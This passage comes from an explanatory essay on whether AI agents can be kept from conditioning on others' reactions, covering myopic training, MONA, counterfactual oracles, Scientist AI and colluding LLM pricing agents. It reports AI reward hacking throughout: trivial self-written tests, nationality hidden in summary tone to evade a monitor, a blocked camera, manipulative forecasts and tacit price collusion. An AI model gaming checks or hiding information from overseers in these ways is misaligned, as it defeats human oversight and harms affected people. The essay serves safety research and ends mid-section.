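This answer is reasonable for a kite but less so for a market. Suppose A could buy the only factory that makes B's product. An LCDT agent would plan as if B would keep setting its usual prices for goods B could no longer make. It would not intend to drive B out of business, but it would also give no weight to doing so. The commenter raised a similar worry about an agent that deletes itself to save disk space because it expects its future self to carry on as before. The researcher replied that the agent would do this in training, where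 people could see and correct it. That works only if training includes a similar situation and the damage is tolerable.

The commenter also suggested adding a separate item to the diagram for the choices open to other agents, and having LCDT treat that item as if it were an agent's decision. The LCDT agent would then assume that it cannot destroy the kite. This would remove the contradiction, but the agent would also believe that many of its actions achieve almost nothing.

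LCDT also allows an agent to change the consequences of another agent's decision. If someone is about to press one of two buttons, an LCDT agent may swap the wires behind them. If A ran the website on which both firms sold their products, it could move B's listings to the last page without expecting B to change its price. The researchers reply that the agent would have no reason to hide what it had done. That makes the interference easier to catch, but LCDT still permits it.

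### Would the agent go on ignoring what it knows?

An intelligent agent will see plenty of evidence that its actions affect other people. If LCDT required it to believe otherwise, we might expect it to abandon that belief eventually.

However, an agent can follow LCDT without holding a false belief. One of the researchers explained in the discussion that the agent should know its influence exists and "just shouldn't care about that." On this reading, LCDT describes what the agent wants, which is high payoffs that don't come through other agents' decisions. A judge can similarly refuse bribes while believing that they work. More evidence about the agent's influence would then give it no reason to change.

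The LCDT agent also has no reason to rewrite itself. It assumes it cannot influence its own later decisions, so it expects changing its program to have no effect.

These replies make it plausible that an LCDT agent would remain one, but the post offers no method for training one. The agent's owner may also want to replace it, since a firm whose agent earns 18 when another program would earn 20.25 has a good reason to switch.

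### Is an LCDT agent too limited to be useful?

As the post admits, an LCDT agent can't ask someone to open a door, since it assumes that asking makes no difference. If its reward comes from a person's approval, it has no reason to prefer one action to another. A commenter thought it could do much better when its reward comes from a sensor or software. It could then pursue its task without wanting to manipulate the people nearby. A pricing agent that earns its reward from sales figures is in roughly this position if its diagram treats customers as a demand curve.

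The researchers also had in mind using LCDT to simulate human deliberation. They imagined a person answering a question with the help of simulated copies of themselves, who could consult further copies in turn. An LCDT agent would try to give the answer this process would reach. It would be rewarded for matching that answer, which it could do without influencing anyone. An ordinary agent might try to make the simulated people more predictable, but an LCDT agent would see no reason to. Its answers could still be dishonest if the simulated people were dishonest.

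The commenter who raised the kite example doubted this would work. An accurate simulation of people deliberating would probably contain parts that count as agents. An LCDT agent would assume it couldn't affect those parts, so it would misjudge the result of almost any change it made to the simulation. One of the researchers agreed that this was "a real concern". He hoped the agent could simulate people by other means, but accepted that doing so efficiently might be impossible.

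## Does training an agent to be short-sighted have the same effect?

The LCDT post gave no method for training the agent it described. Researchers do know how to train a myopic agent, which ignores the distant future and so should have little reason to fear a price war.

However, a myopic agent still takes into account other agents' reactions that come before its horizon ends. Suppose A's program maximizes only today's profit. If B changes its price once a week, A will usually undercut it, because B can't respond today. But if B's software matches any price within a minute, A's sales for the day are 10 minus its own price, and A's best price is 5.50. A then chooses that price because it expects B to match it.

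With a slightly longer horizon, threats can also influence the agent. Suppose both firms set prices once a day, and B charges 5.50 until A undercuts it, then charges 4 forever. A can charge 5.50 or 4 and looks two days ahead.

| A's plan | Profit today | Profit tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undercut today | 22.50 | 18 | 40.50 |
| Hold today, undercut tomorrow | 20.25 | 22.50 | 42.75 |

A holds its price today and plans to undercut tomorrow. But the next day it looks two days ahead again and puts off undercutting for another day. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the same pattern in an agent that keeps replanning. An agent with a fixed deadline two days away would undercut on the second day.

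For A to ignore B's threat, A's horizon therefore has to end before B can react, which may be within minutes if B uses fast software.

### What the training changes

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that are rewarded. Ordinary training credits each action with its own reward and those that follow. Myopic training credits an action only with rewards inside the horizon, so outcomes beyond the horizon never make it more or less likely.

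Making a Q-learning program short-sighted means setting its discount factor to 0. In Harrington's example, the program's ratings then equal the current profits, 4 for the high price and 6 for undercutting, so it undercuts.

Short-sighted, or myopic, training changes what is rewarded, but doesn't directly control how the agent reasons. *Open Problems in Myopia*, a blog post by Hubinger and a co-author, distinguishes myopic training from *myopic cognition*, in which the agent itself cares only about the near future. According to the post, myopic training may produce myopic cognition but is not enough to guarantee it, and nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely.

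### MONA

An agent that cared only about immediate reward would be useless for most long tasks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way round this. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person or another AI system. The agent can therefore learn to take useful first steps, but only if the overseer can see in advance that they are useful.

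The Google DeepMind researchers wanted to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent takes several steps that together earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They used Everitt and colleagues' check for instrumental control incentives to prove that a MONA agent has no such incentive over later states and rewards. It still has an incentive to control the current approval, so it may gain by misleading the overseer about the step it is taking.

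Researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The agent also earned a reward for the share of the tests its code passed. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent received the same rewards, but its test-writing got no credit for the code's later success. It scored lower than the ordinary agent on its own tests, but higher on a separate set of good ones.

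The second setting was a simulated loan office. The model first summarised an application, without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

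The MONA agent reached roughly that score. The ordinary agent exceeded it by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, which described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never penalised either agent. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not. In one run they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid it. They suspect that the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training.

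The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. In the researchers' released data for a neural-network agent, ordinary training led to this trick 91.5% of the time and to the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time, according to *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026). With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. An agent that had already learned the trick also stopped using it when trained with MONA, which suggests that MONA changes the incentive and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the trick.

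The loss of performance is easiest to see in the loan office, where the MONA agent gave up every point above 0.4 that it could have earned by using nationality. The designers were glad to lose those points, but MONA would equally rule out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. They doubt that MONA could have found it, and advise against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could still mostly detect and correct.

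None of these settings has a second agent with interests of its own, but the researchers also built another in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent valued the item more than the other did in half of the auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at a price of about a penny, and expected MONA, which trained them on one auction at a time, to keep them competing.

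Both the MONA agents and the ordinary agents competed. During training, the ordinary agents tried several ways of coordinating, such as opening with a bid of 0.0001 to signal a high valuation and 0.01 to signal a low one, but never settled on any of them. The researchers blame problems with the training setup. Because no lasting collusion appeared, the test can't show whether MONA would have prevented it.

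### The overseer can be strategic too

MONA relies on the overseer's foresight instead of the agent's. If A's overseer is a manager who understands B, the manager will consider B's expected response when deciding what to approve. Suppose the manager uses a discount factor of 0.9 and B follows Harrington's rule.

| A's price today | Profit today | Manager's estimate of later profit, in today's money | Total |
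|---|---|---|---|
| 5.50 | 20.25 | 182.25 | 202.50 |
| 4 | 22.50 | 162 | 184.50 |

A myopic agent trained on these totals will charge 5.50. Farquhar and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which they present as a strength of MONA. If the approval correctly measures the best achievable future reward, MONA finds a policy that is optimal over the whole task. In a market where the most profitable policy is to hold prices high, an overseer whose approval was this accurate would teach a myopic agent to hold prices high.

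If the manager assumed that B's later prices didn't depend on A's price today, the second column of figures would be the same in both rows, so the agent would undercut. The agent would therefore obey the fixed-forecast ban only if the manager did too. This is Breyer's problem again, though somewhat reduced, because the manager has to put a number on each action and could record it.

The overseer's foresight can also influence the agent's training even if nobody thinks about rivals. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on what actually happens. In the safest, the overseer only predicts whether an action will help. In a riskier version, the overseer simulates the rest of the task. In the riskiest, the overseer waits for the real outcome and bases approval on it, which recreates ordinary training.

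One version of the loan office experiment based approval on simulated outcomes. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the summary earned approval if the decision was right. The agent soon learned to sway the frozen copy through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. Similarly, a firm that calculated approval by running each price against a simulation of B's software would teach its agent how B reacts.

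Predicted approval avoids this but is harder to produce. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with simple models that had learned from examples to recognise the intended behaviour and the trick. The best run never used the trick, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work, and mostly ran each version once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that usually fails has little chance to cheat. The result is therefore weaker evidence that predicted approval is safe than that it made the task harder.

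Richard Ngo questioned the whole approach in 2020, mainly on the grounds that myopic training makes the supervisor do the agent's hardest work. An ordinary supervisor can wait for the reply to an agent's email before rewarding the agent, but a myopic supervisor has to judge the email when the agent sends it. A supervisor who judges actions by their expected results may also bring back the danger that myopia was meant to remove. If a series of actions would lead the supervisor to a mistakenly favourable view of the outcome, each action earns approval for bringing that outcome closer, just as ordinary training would reward it. Hubinger reports a related example of Ngo's, in which an agent plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. A supervisor who reads the novel may be persuaded by it, and one who doesn't will struggle to predict its effects.

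Defenders of myopic training replied that someone has to predict long-term effects, since nobody can wait a century before giving feedback, and that it is safer for people to make these predictions than for the agent to make them. They also thought that errors in approval would do less harm than errors in reward. In a well-known example, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. Its reward function allowed this, but a person judging each move would not have approved. An overseer helped by other AI systems might also judge more than an unaided person could.

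MONA's results give each side some support. The agents did useful work even when the approval was imperfect, as the defenders had hoped, but the cheating came back once approval depended on outcomes, much as Ngo had feared. Neither side thought myopic training was likely to make a capable agent think myopically.

In a report on AI systems that might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects training aimed at long-term results to make long-term goals more likely, even when each training episode is short. An agent that learns to please a far-sighted overseer could come to share the overseer's concern for the long term, and might keep it after the overseer is gone.

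### Hidden incentives

Training can also reward foresight by accident. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a simple test for this in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| | Previous move: cooperate | Previous move: defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate now | 0 | −1 |
| Defect now | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's by 1. An agent trained only on its current reward should therefore defect every time, and with a basic learning method it did.

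The researchers then added *population-based training*, a common way of tuning learning programs that trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often learned to cooperate, though each still learned only from its current reward. An agent that has been cooperating with itself tends to score higher when agents are compared, so the tuning process copies it.

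A retailer could do the same without noticing. Suppose it runs a myopic pricing program in each of a hundred towns, and every month it copies the settings from its most profitable shops to its least profitable ones. The most profitable shops may well be the ones where neither side has started a price war. Settings that keep prices high would then spread, even if every program were still myopic.

Even without population-based training, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 failed the test in three of five runs, cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Because the program usually repeats its last move, it mostly encounters cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which loses 0.5. This can make cooperation look about as good as defection, even though switching to defection would always increase the program's immediate reward.

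The same can happen in the two-firm market if B copies A's last price. A myopic program that doesn't take B's price into account may then rate a price of 5.50 above 4. Arora and colleagues produce this effect on purpose by holding each price for a block of periods, while here it occurs because the program tends to repeat its prices.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. They ran several copies of the environment and moved each agent to a different copy after every round, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever agent came next. This reduced cooperation to nearly its original level in the simple tests, but cooperation stayed as high as 20% in some runs with few agents and very frequent replacement.

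Context swapping didn't work well in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender whose choices changed what its users liked and which users stayed. There, population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but also made users' interests drift faster and further. For the retailer, context swapping would mean rotating its programs among the towns. That assumes the towns don't affect one another, which would be false if the same rival operated in all of them and responded to a price cut in one town by cutting its prices everywhere.

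### Retraining on long-term results

Many recommender systems choose one item at a time, picking whichever has the highest predicted score. They can still favor long-term results, because the score may itself be a long-term measure. In 2016, for example, YouTube was using a prediction of how long the user would go on watching after the recommended video.

Carroll and colleagues show what happens when a company keeps retraining such a system:

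1. The system recommends the items with the highest predicted long-term score.
2. The company records how long users actually kept watching.
3. It trains the system to predict those results, and deploys it again.

Each round improves the system's choices based on what followed its earlier ones. If the predictions are accurate enough, the system approaches the policy that ordinary long-horizon training would find. Its real horizon is the longest one in the measure it predicts. Carroll and colleagues add that accurate predictions are hard to get, that users change, and that real systems also filter and reorder their recommendations. Nobody had yet studied how much these complications weaken the effect in practice.

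The same is true of a pricing program that picks the price with the highest predicted profit for the next quarter. It makes one choice at a time, but the quarterly profits it learns from already reflect B's responses, so each retraining moves its price closer to the best one given those responses. An inspector who checked only whether the program planned ahead would miss this.

A shorter horizon does not always reduce harmful influence. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system loses 100 points when it first shows a user conspiracy theories, because the user dislikes them, but earns 100 points each time it shows them once the user has come to believe them. The system has a reason to do this only if it looks at least three steps ahead. Clickbait, by contrast, earns more clicks immediately but reduces the user's trust later, so a myopic system chooses it and a more far-sighted one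 may not. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

### Myopic agents that cooperate anyway

Even if training made an agent care only about the present, two lines of reasoning that Hubinger describes could still lead it to act as if it cared about the future. In the post's example, a myopic agent should press a button that gives it 1 point now and takes 10 points from the agent in the next episode.

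The first line of reasoning relies on the agent knowing that its predecessor faced the same choice and reasons the same way. If the agent presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and the agent ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, and it gets 0. An agent that reasons like this will refrain, although its choice can't affect what its predecessor did.

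Two firms that use the same pricing program could reason this way even in a single round. If A assumes that B's program will choose the same price as its own, A compares a profit of 20.25 if both charge 5.50 with 18 if both charge 4, and charges 5.50. Shortening A's horizon can't prevent this. A fixed-forecast ban does prohibit it, because A's forecast of B's price depends on A's own choice, even though A isn't influencing B.

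The second line of reasoning depends on the agent not knowing where it is in time. Suppose pressing the button gives the agent 1 point but takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that assigns more than a 10% probability to being past step 1,000 expects to lose more than it gains, so it doesn't press the button. For the same reason, an agent that can't tell training from deployment might behave well in both.

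The post also gives a version with two players, in which there is a 50% chance that each receives the other's payoff. Something like this could happen if a software company sold one pricing program to both A and B, and the program had no information about which firm it was pricing for. Its expected profit would then be the average of the two firms' profits. If the other firm charges 5.50, the program's expected profit is 20.25 from charging 5.50 and 18 from charging 4. If the other firm charges 4, it is 18 either way. Undercutting therefore never raises the program's expected profit, however short its horizon.

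Hubinger suggests looking for a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, whose agents would always defect against copies of themselves and never doubt which time step they were in. Ordinary causal reasoning meets the first condition because it treats a copy's choice as fixed. But a causal reasoner that can rewrite itself may notice that agents who cooperate with their copies earn more, and change itself to cooperate too. The post also notes that myopia doesn't determine what an agent wants. An agent that only wants to leave the button alone is perfectly myopic and will never press it. A pricing agent could be just as myopic and want to keep its price at 5.50.

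## Can a forecaster be trained to ignore how people react to its forecasts?

Alignment researchers call a system that only answers questions about the future an *oracle*, and some have proposed it as a safer kind of AI. An oracle can still act strategically, because people act on forecasts and their reactions can affect whether a forecast comes true. A forecaster that chooses its answer because of those reactions is engaging in strategic conditioning.

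Even arbitrary forecasts can have this effect. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people made the same kind of choice five times while an AI predicted each choice. The AI's method never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people's choices moved towards its predictions.

### A forecast that causes bank runs

Suppose an AI publishes its forecast p of the probability of a bank run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. Without a published forecast, the chance of a run is 0.2. Once depositors read the forecast, the chance becomes 0.2 + 0.7p. The only *self-consistent* forecast, meaning one that is still correct after people have read it, is 2/3, since 0.2 + 0.7 × 2/3 = 2/3.

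The AI's developers score it by squared error, the square of the difference between p and the outcome, where a run counts as 1 and no run as 0. If the AI announces two thirds, its expected error is 0.22. If it announces 100%, a run follows 90% of the time, giving an error of 0, and the other 10% of the time the error is 1, so the expected error is 0.10. No other forecast has a lower expected error. A forecaster that anticipates the reaction and optimizes its score will therefore announce 100%, which is wrong and makes a run much more likely.

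This happens because expected squared error is the sum of two parts:

(forecast − true chance)² + true chance × (1 − true chance).

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. A weather forecaster can't change the weather, so it can reduce only the first part and does best by being accurate. The bank forecaster can also reduce the second part by making a run almost certain. When it forecasts two thirds, the parts are 0 and 0.22, and when it forecasts 100%, they are 0.01 and 0.09.

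Suppose the forecaster treats the reaction as fixed, and its developers repeatedly retrain it to match the latest frequency of runs. If it starts by forecasting 20%, runs occur 34% of the time, so its next forecast is 34%. Later forecasts rise to 44%, then 51%, and eventually settle at two thirds. This forecaster obeys the fixed-forecast ban. It also has no regret, whereas the one that announces 100% has a regret of 0.01, because 90% would have been a better forecast if depositors had reacted the same way. As in the pricing example, the agent with regret gets the better result.

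### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

Under a *proper scoring rule* such as squared error, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, provided the forecast doesn't affect the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* whether any such rule still makes honest reporting the best strategy when the forecast does affect the event.

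For any scoring rule the developers choose, there are provably some reactions for which the only self-consistent forecast doesn't get the best score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how reactions vary, a self-consistent forecast that avoids probabilities of 0 and 1 almost never gets the best score.

If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, developers can choose a rule that keeps the error as small as they like, but it has to penalise mistakes far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With an exponential rule of the kind Oesterheld and colleagues use, the bank forecaster would announce 70% when the true chance is 69%. To get that close, the rule has to penalise a small error near two thirds about 117,000 times as heavily as the same error near one half. They proved that every rule with this kind of accuracy has stakes that grow exponentially.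 An AI trained on such a rule might learn very little about the probabilities where mistakes are barely penalised.

With three or more outcomes, such as a bank surviving, merging or failing, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength.

Developers can also score only the first part of the squared error, the gap between the forecast and the true chance. The bank forecaster then gets its best score by forecasting two thirds, where the gap is zero. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that this works in general if a correct forecast exists. Since the true chance is unknown, the developers have to estimate the gap from at least two outcomes that followed the same forecast. That is feasible for daily traffic forecasts but difficult for the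 collapse of a particular bank.

Developers could also ask for *conditional forecasts*, such as the chance of a bank run if the central bank guarantees deposits and the chance if it doesn't. If the forecast affects depositors only through the central bank's decision, neither number depends on what the forecaster announces. However, the forecaster can now try to influence the decision. Suppose policy A succeeds 50% of the time and policy B 25% of the time, and an official picks whichever has the better forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.25. If it claims that A succeeds only 20% of the time, the official picks B, the expected error falls to about 0.19, and the false forecast for A is never tested.

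*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes that two forecasters compete, each receiving its own score minus the other's. Steering the official towards a more predictable policy then raises both forecasters' own scores equally, so neither gains from it. Hudson proved that the official can find the best policy this way, and that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only such zero-sum scoring makes this possible. In a small simulation with eight possible actions, zero-sum training also removed manipulation that models had already learned. The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, which real forecasters don't.

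### How training could produce a manipulative forecaster

In Abram Demski's 2019 story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", people argue over whether a prediction machine will learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. The answer depends partly on how the machine is trained.

Ordinary training on prediction nudges each forecast towards the outcome that followed it. In the bank example, a run nudges the forecast up and a quiet week nudges it down, and the nudges balance when the forecast is two thirds. A Q-learning program would instead try many forecasts and record the average score of each. It would learn that 100% scores best, even if it had no information about depositors. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that policy gradients, another common method of reinforcement learning, also favour the manipulative forecast. The difference matters for language models because developers usually train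 them first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning.

Hudson lists several ways the incentive could appear even if developers avoid training on a forecast's effects. A model might learn to search for the forecast that will score best. Developers might keep the best-scoring models, which can accidentally reward influence, as Krueger and colleagues found with population-based training. Or a model trained only on past events, which it could not affect, might behave differently once it can detect that people will read its forecasts.

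*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a test. Researchers tell a model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, and then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They repeat the question after telling it that they will ignore the answer. If the model favours simple experiments only in the first case, it may be choosing futures that are easy to predict.

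### The counterfactual oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes scoring a forecaster only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the answer, waits to see what happens and rewards the forecaster for accuracy. The rest of the time, the forecaster receives no reward and is switched off before anyone sees the answer. It therefore can't earn rewards by influencing readers, however capable it is.

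In the bank example, this *counterfactual oracle* would announce 20%, the chance of a run if nobody sees a forecast. Once depositors read that forecast, the chance rises to 34%.

| Forecaster | Announces | True chance after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipates the reaction | 100% | 90% | 0.10 |
| Treats the reaction as fixed and is retrained | 67% | 67% | 0.22 |
| Counterfactual oracle | 20% | 34% | 0.24 |

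The counterfactual oracle has the worst score but causes the fewest bank runs. Publishing the self-consistent forecast more than triples the risk of a run, even though that forecast is accurate. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when we ask about future dangers, we want answers that help prevent them. A counterfactual oracle suits that purpose because it predicts what would happen if nobody were warned. It is less useful to a depositor who wants to know how safe the bank is now that everyone has read the forecast.

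A forecaster trained to predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast can be wrong when people do see it, and more training doesn't correct this error. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. For example, if a company would make 6 with the prediction hidden, the network correctly predicted 6 for that case, but publishing the prediction raised the profit to 7.8. A published prediction of 10.5 would have been accurate, because the company would then have made 10.5.

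The design also needs a lot of data. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, the forecaster needs about 50,000 questions to get 500 training examples. Nobody can use the hidden answers, even in an emergency. People also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even though the answer is hidden.

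*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version that hides answers only inside the model the system uses for planning. This avoids discarding real answers, but the forecast is only as accurate as the model's predictions about a world without the forecast. The method is similar to a path-specific objective whose default is that nobody reads the answer.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that people who have just read an answer are not in a world where nobody reads it. Heitzig prefers forecasts that remain correct after publication, but sees a danger when several forecasts meet that condition. In a bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. A forecaster that can choose between 10% and 90% more or less decides whether the bank survives. If the forecaster is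 repeatedly retrained, the outcome depends instead on its initial forecast, because forecasts that start below 60% move to 10% and those that start above 60% move to 90%.

Heitzig's solution is to have the forecaster report a range fixed by a mathematical rule, so that it has no choice to abuse. For simple questions, the range runs from the chance with no forecast to the self-consistent value reached by repeated updating. In the first bank example, this is 20% to 67%. Whichever number in the range depositors settle on, the true chance will also be in the range. However, a range this wide may not help a depositor much.

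### Scientist AI

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a more ambitious forecaster called Scientist AI. In *Introducing LawZero*, which announces the nonprofit developing it, he compares Scientist AI to a psychologist, who "can study a sociopath without acting like one".

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed technical version. Before training, software would rewrite most texts as records of who said what. "The bank is safe" might become "the bank's chairman said on Monday that the bank is safe", and the forecaster would separately estimate whether the bank really is safe. This is meant to make the forecaster treat people's goals and lies as evidence to explain, instead of learning to imitate them.

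The forecaster then learns from a fixed set of these records to estimate the probability that follows from them and a broad set of starting assumptions. Training may not reward, penalise or select a forecaster for the effects that publishing its answers would have, a requirement Bengio and colleagues call *consequence invariance*. This also prevents developers from choosing between two trained versions based on which was more accurate after release. They may add what happened after release to the records for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

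The forecaster also learns to treat a published forecast as an outside event with its own effects. Asked how likely a bank run would be if the published forecast were 40%, it should answer 48%. It can therefore predict accurately how depositors will react, but has no reason to prefer one reaction to another.

A separate program, the *scaffold*, decides what to publish by following rules that people can inspect. In the bank example, it would look for a forecast that remains correct after publication and find one, a two-thirds chance of a run. It would then query the forecaster about how much harm publication might do compared with silence. Publishing this forecast raises the odds of a run eightfold, from 1:4 to 2:1, so a strict limit would block it. However, the silence might alarm depositors who knew the rule.

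With this design, training doesn't teach the forecaster to account for people's reactions, but the system as a whole still accounts for them. The scaffold withholds a forecast because of how depositors would react, which a ban on influence would forbid. The advantage is that anyone can read the scaffold's rules. MONA similarly moves foresight from the agent to an overseer.

### What has been shown about Scientist AI

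Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on how likely training is to produce a dangerous forecaster. They group all possible forecasters by how far they are from the target. The chance of ending up with a dangerous one is then at most

the largest share of dangerous forecasters in any group × the most that training could multiply that share.

For illustration, if at most one in a billion forecasters in every group were dangerous, and training made them at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because a dangerous forecaster would have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions. They also argue that training shouldn't favour such forecasters, since it never rewards the effects of their forecasts. These arguments are plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish that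 either the share or the increase from training is small in a real system.

The theorem also concerns harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, so it may not cover a bank run started by a moderately exaggerated forecast. It does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the guarantee holds when several such forecasters interact. They also specify what the rewriting software must achieve but do not provide a finished method. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the forecaster with independent checks, which seems sensible given how much is still unproven.

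### Predicting people who act strategically

A forecaster that never tries to influence anyone still has to predict people who act on what they expect others to do. Depositors often join a run because they expect others to join, and a firm may hold its price because it fears a price war. To predict their behavior, the forecaster has to work through the same reasoning.

Suppose firm A asks the forecaster what price an experienced manager would charge in the two-firm market. If such managers expect B to match any cut, the accurate answer is 5.50. If A then charges whatever the forecaster predicts, its price depends on B's anticipated response, just as it would if the manager had set it. This is true even though the forecaster gains nothing from A's profits, and even if its training was perfectly consequence-invariant. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't stop people from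 using the forecaster as part of an agent.

A could get a different answer by asking which price would earn the most if B's price stayed at 5.50. The forecaster should then answer 4.375. A court enforcing a fixed-forecast ban on a firm that uses such a forecaster would therefore have to control the firm's questions as well as the forecaster's training.

Another worry is that a system able to model schemers in detail might start to scheme. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner inside the forecaster would have to distort many safety forecasts in a coordinated way, and training would penalise the resulting inaccuracy. The forecaster must also explain its answers through statements whose probabilities have to fit together, so a false explanation should often show up as an inconsistency. But they acknowledge that the forecaster could hold beliefs it can't put into words, which wouldn't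 appear in any explanation.

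## Do language-model agents comply when told or trained not to coordinate?

A firm can use plain English to tell a *language-model agent*, a large language model that acts over many steps, how to set prices. Breyer's order might therefore be easier to give to such an agent than to a manager. Researchers have tried several instructions of this kind in simulated markets, with conflicting results. The same instruction not to collude lowered sellers' prices to the competitive level with one model but raised them further above that level with another.

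Most of these experiments use the market in which Calvano and his colleagues tested Q-learning. Each unit costs $1 to make, and in each round up to 100 customers choose between two sellers' similar products or buy nothing. The competitive price is about $1.47, at which each seller earns about $22.30 a round. A single owner of both sellers would charge about $1.92 and earn about $33.80 from each. The agents don't know the demand curve and can't talk to each other. They usually see both sellers' past prices and their own sales and profits.

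### How wording changes prices

The other pricing experiments build on *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), in which two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent read the recent market history and its notes from the round before, then wrote its reasoning, updated its notes and chose a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention retaliation, price wars or cooperation.

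Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the agent's instructions that differed by only a few lines. In the *profit prompt*, they told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the *undercutting prompt*, they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and noted that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit prompt led to higher prices, with total profits close to what a single owner would have earned. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

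*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit prompt again led to higher prices, with 76% of runs ending above the competitive level, compared with 29% for the undercutting prompt. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models in the same market. All three proprietary models, including GPT-5, kept profits above the competitive level even with three sellers.

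Fish and colleagues also looked into why prices were high, and found that agents with the profit prompt wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, the researchers rewound some runs, replaced an agent's notes with notes about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose again. The agent then chose a substantially higher price. Notes about undercutting had the opposite effect.

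This is good evidence of strategic conditioning, since the planted notes changed only what the agent had written about how its rival might respond. It doesn't show how much of the original price increase came from concern about the rival's response.

A second test, based on how agents responded to each other's past prices, is less convincing. According to figures Garra reports from the original study, an agent with the profit prompt charged about 1 cent more after its rival had charged 10 cents more. Fish and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with a reward–punishment scheme. But an agent that chose the most profitable price against its rival's last one would raise its price even more, by about 4 cents in this price range.

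### Told to be short-sighted

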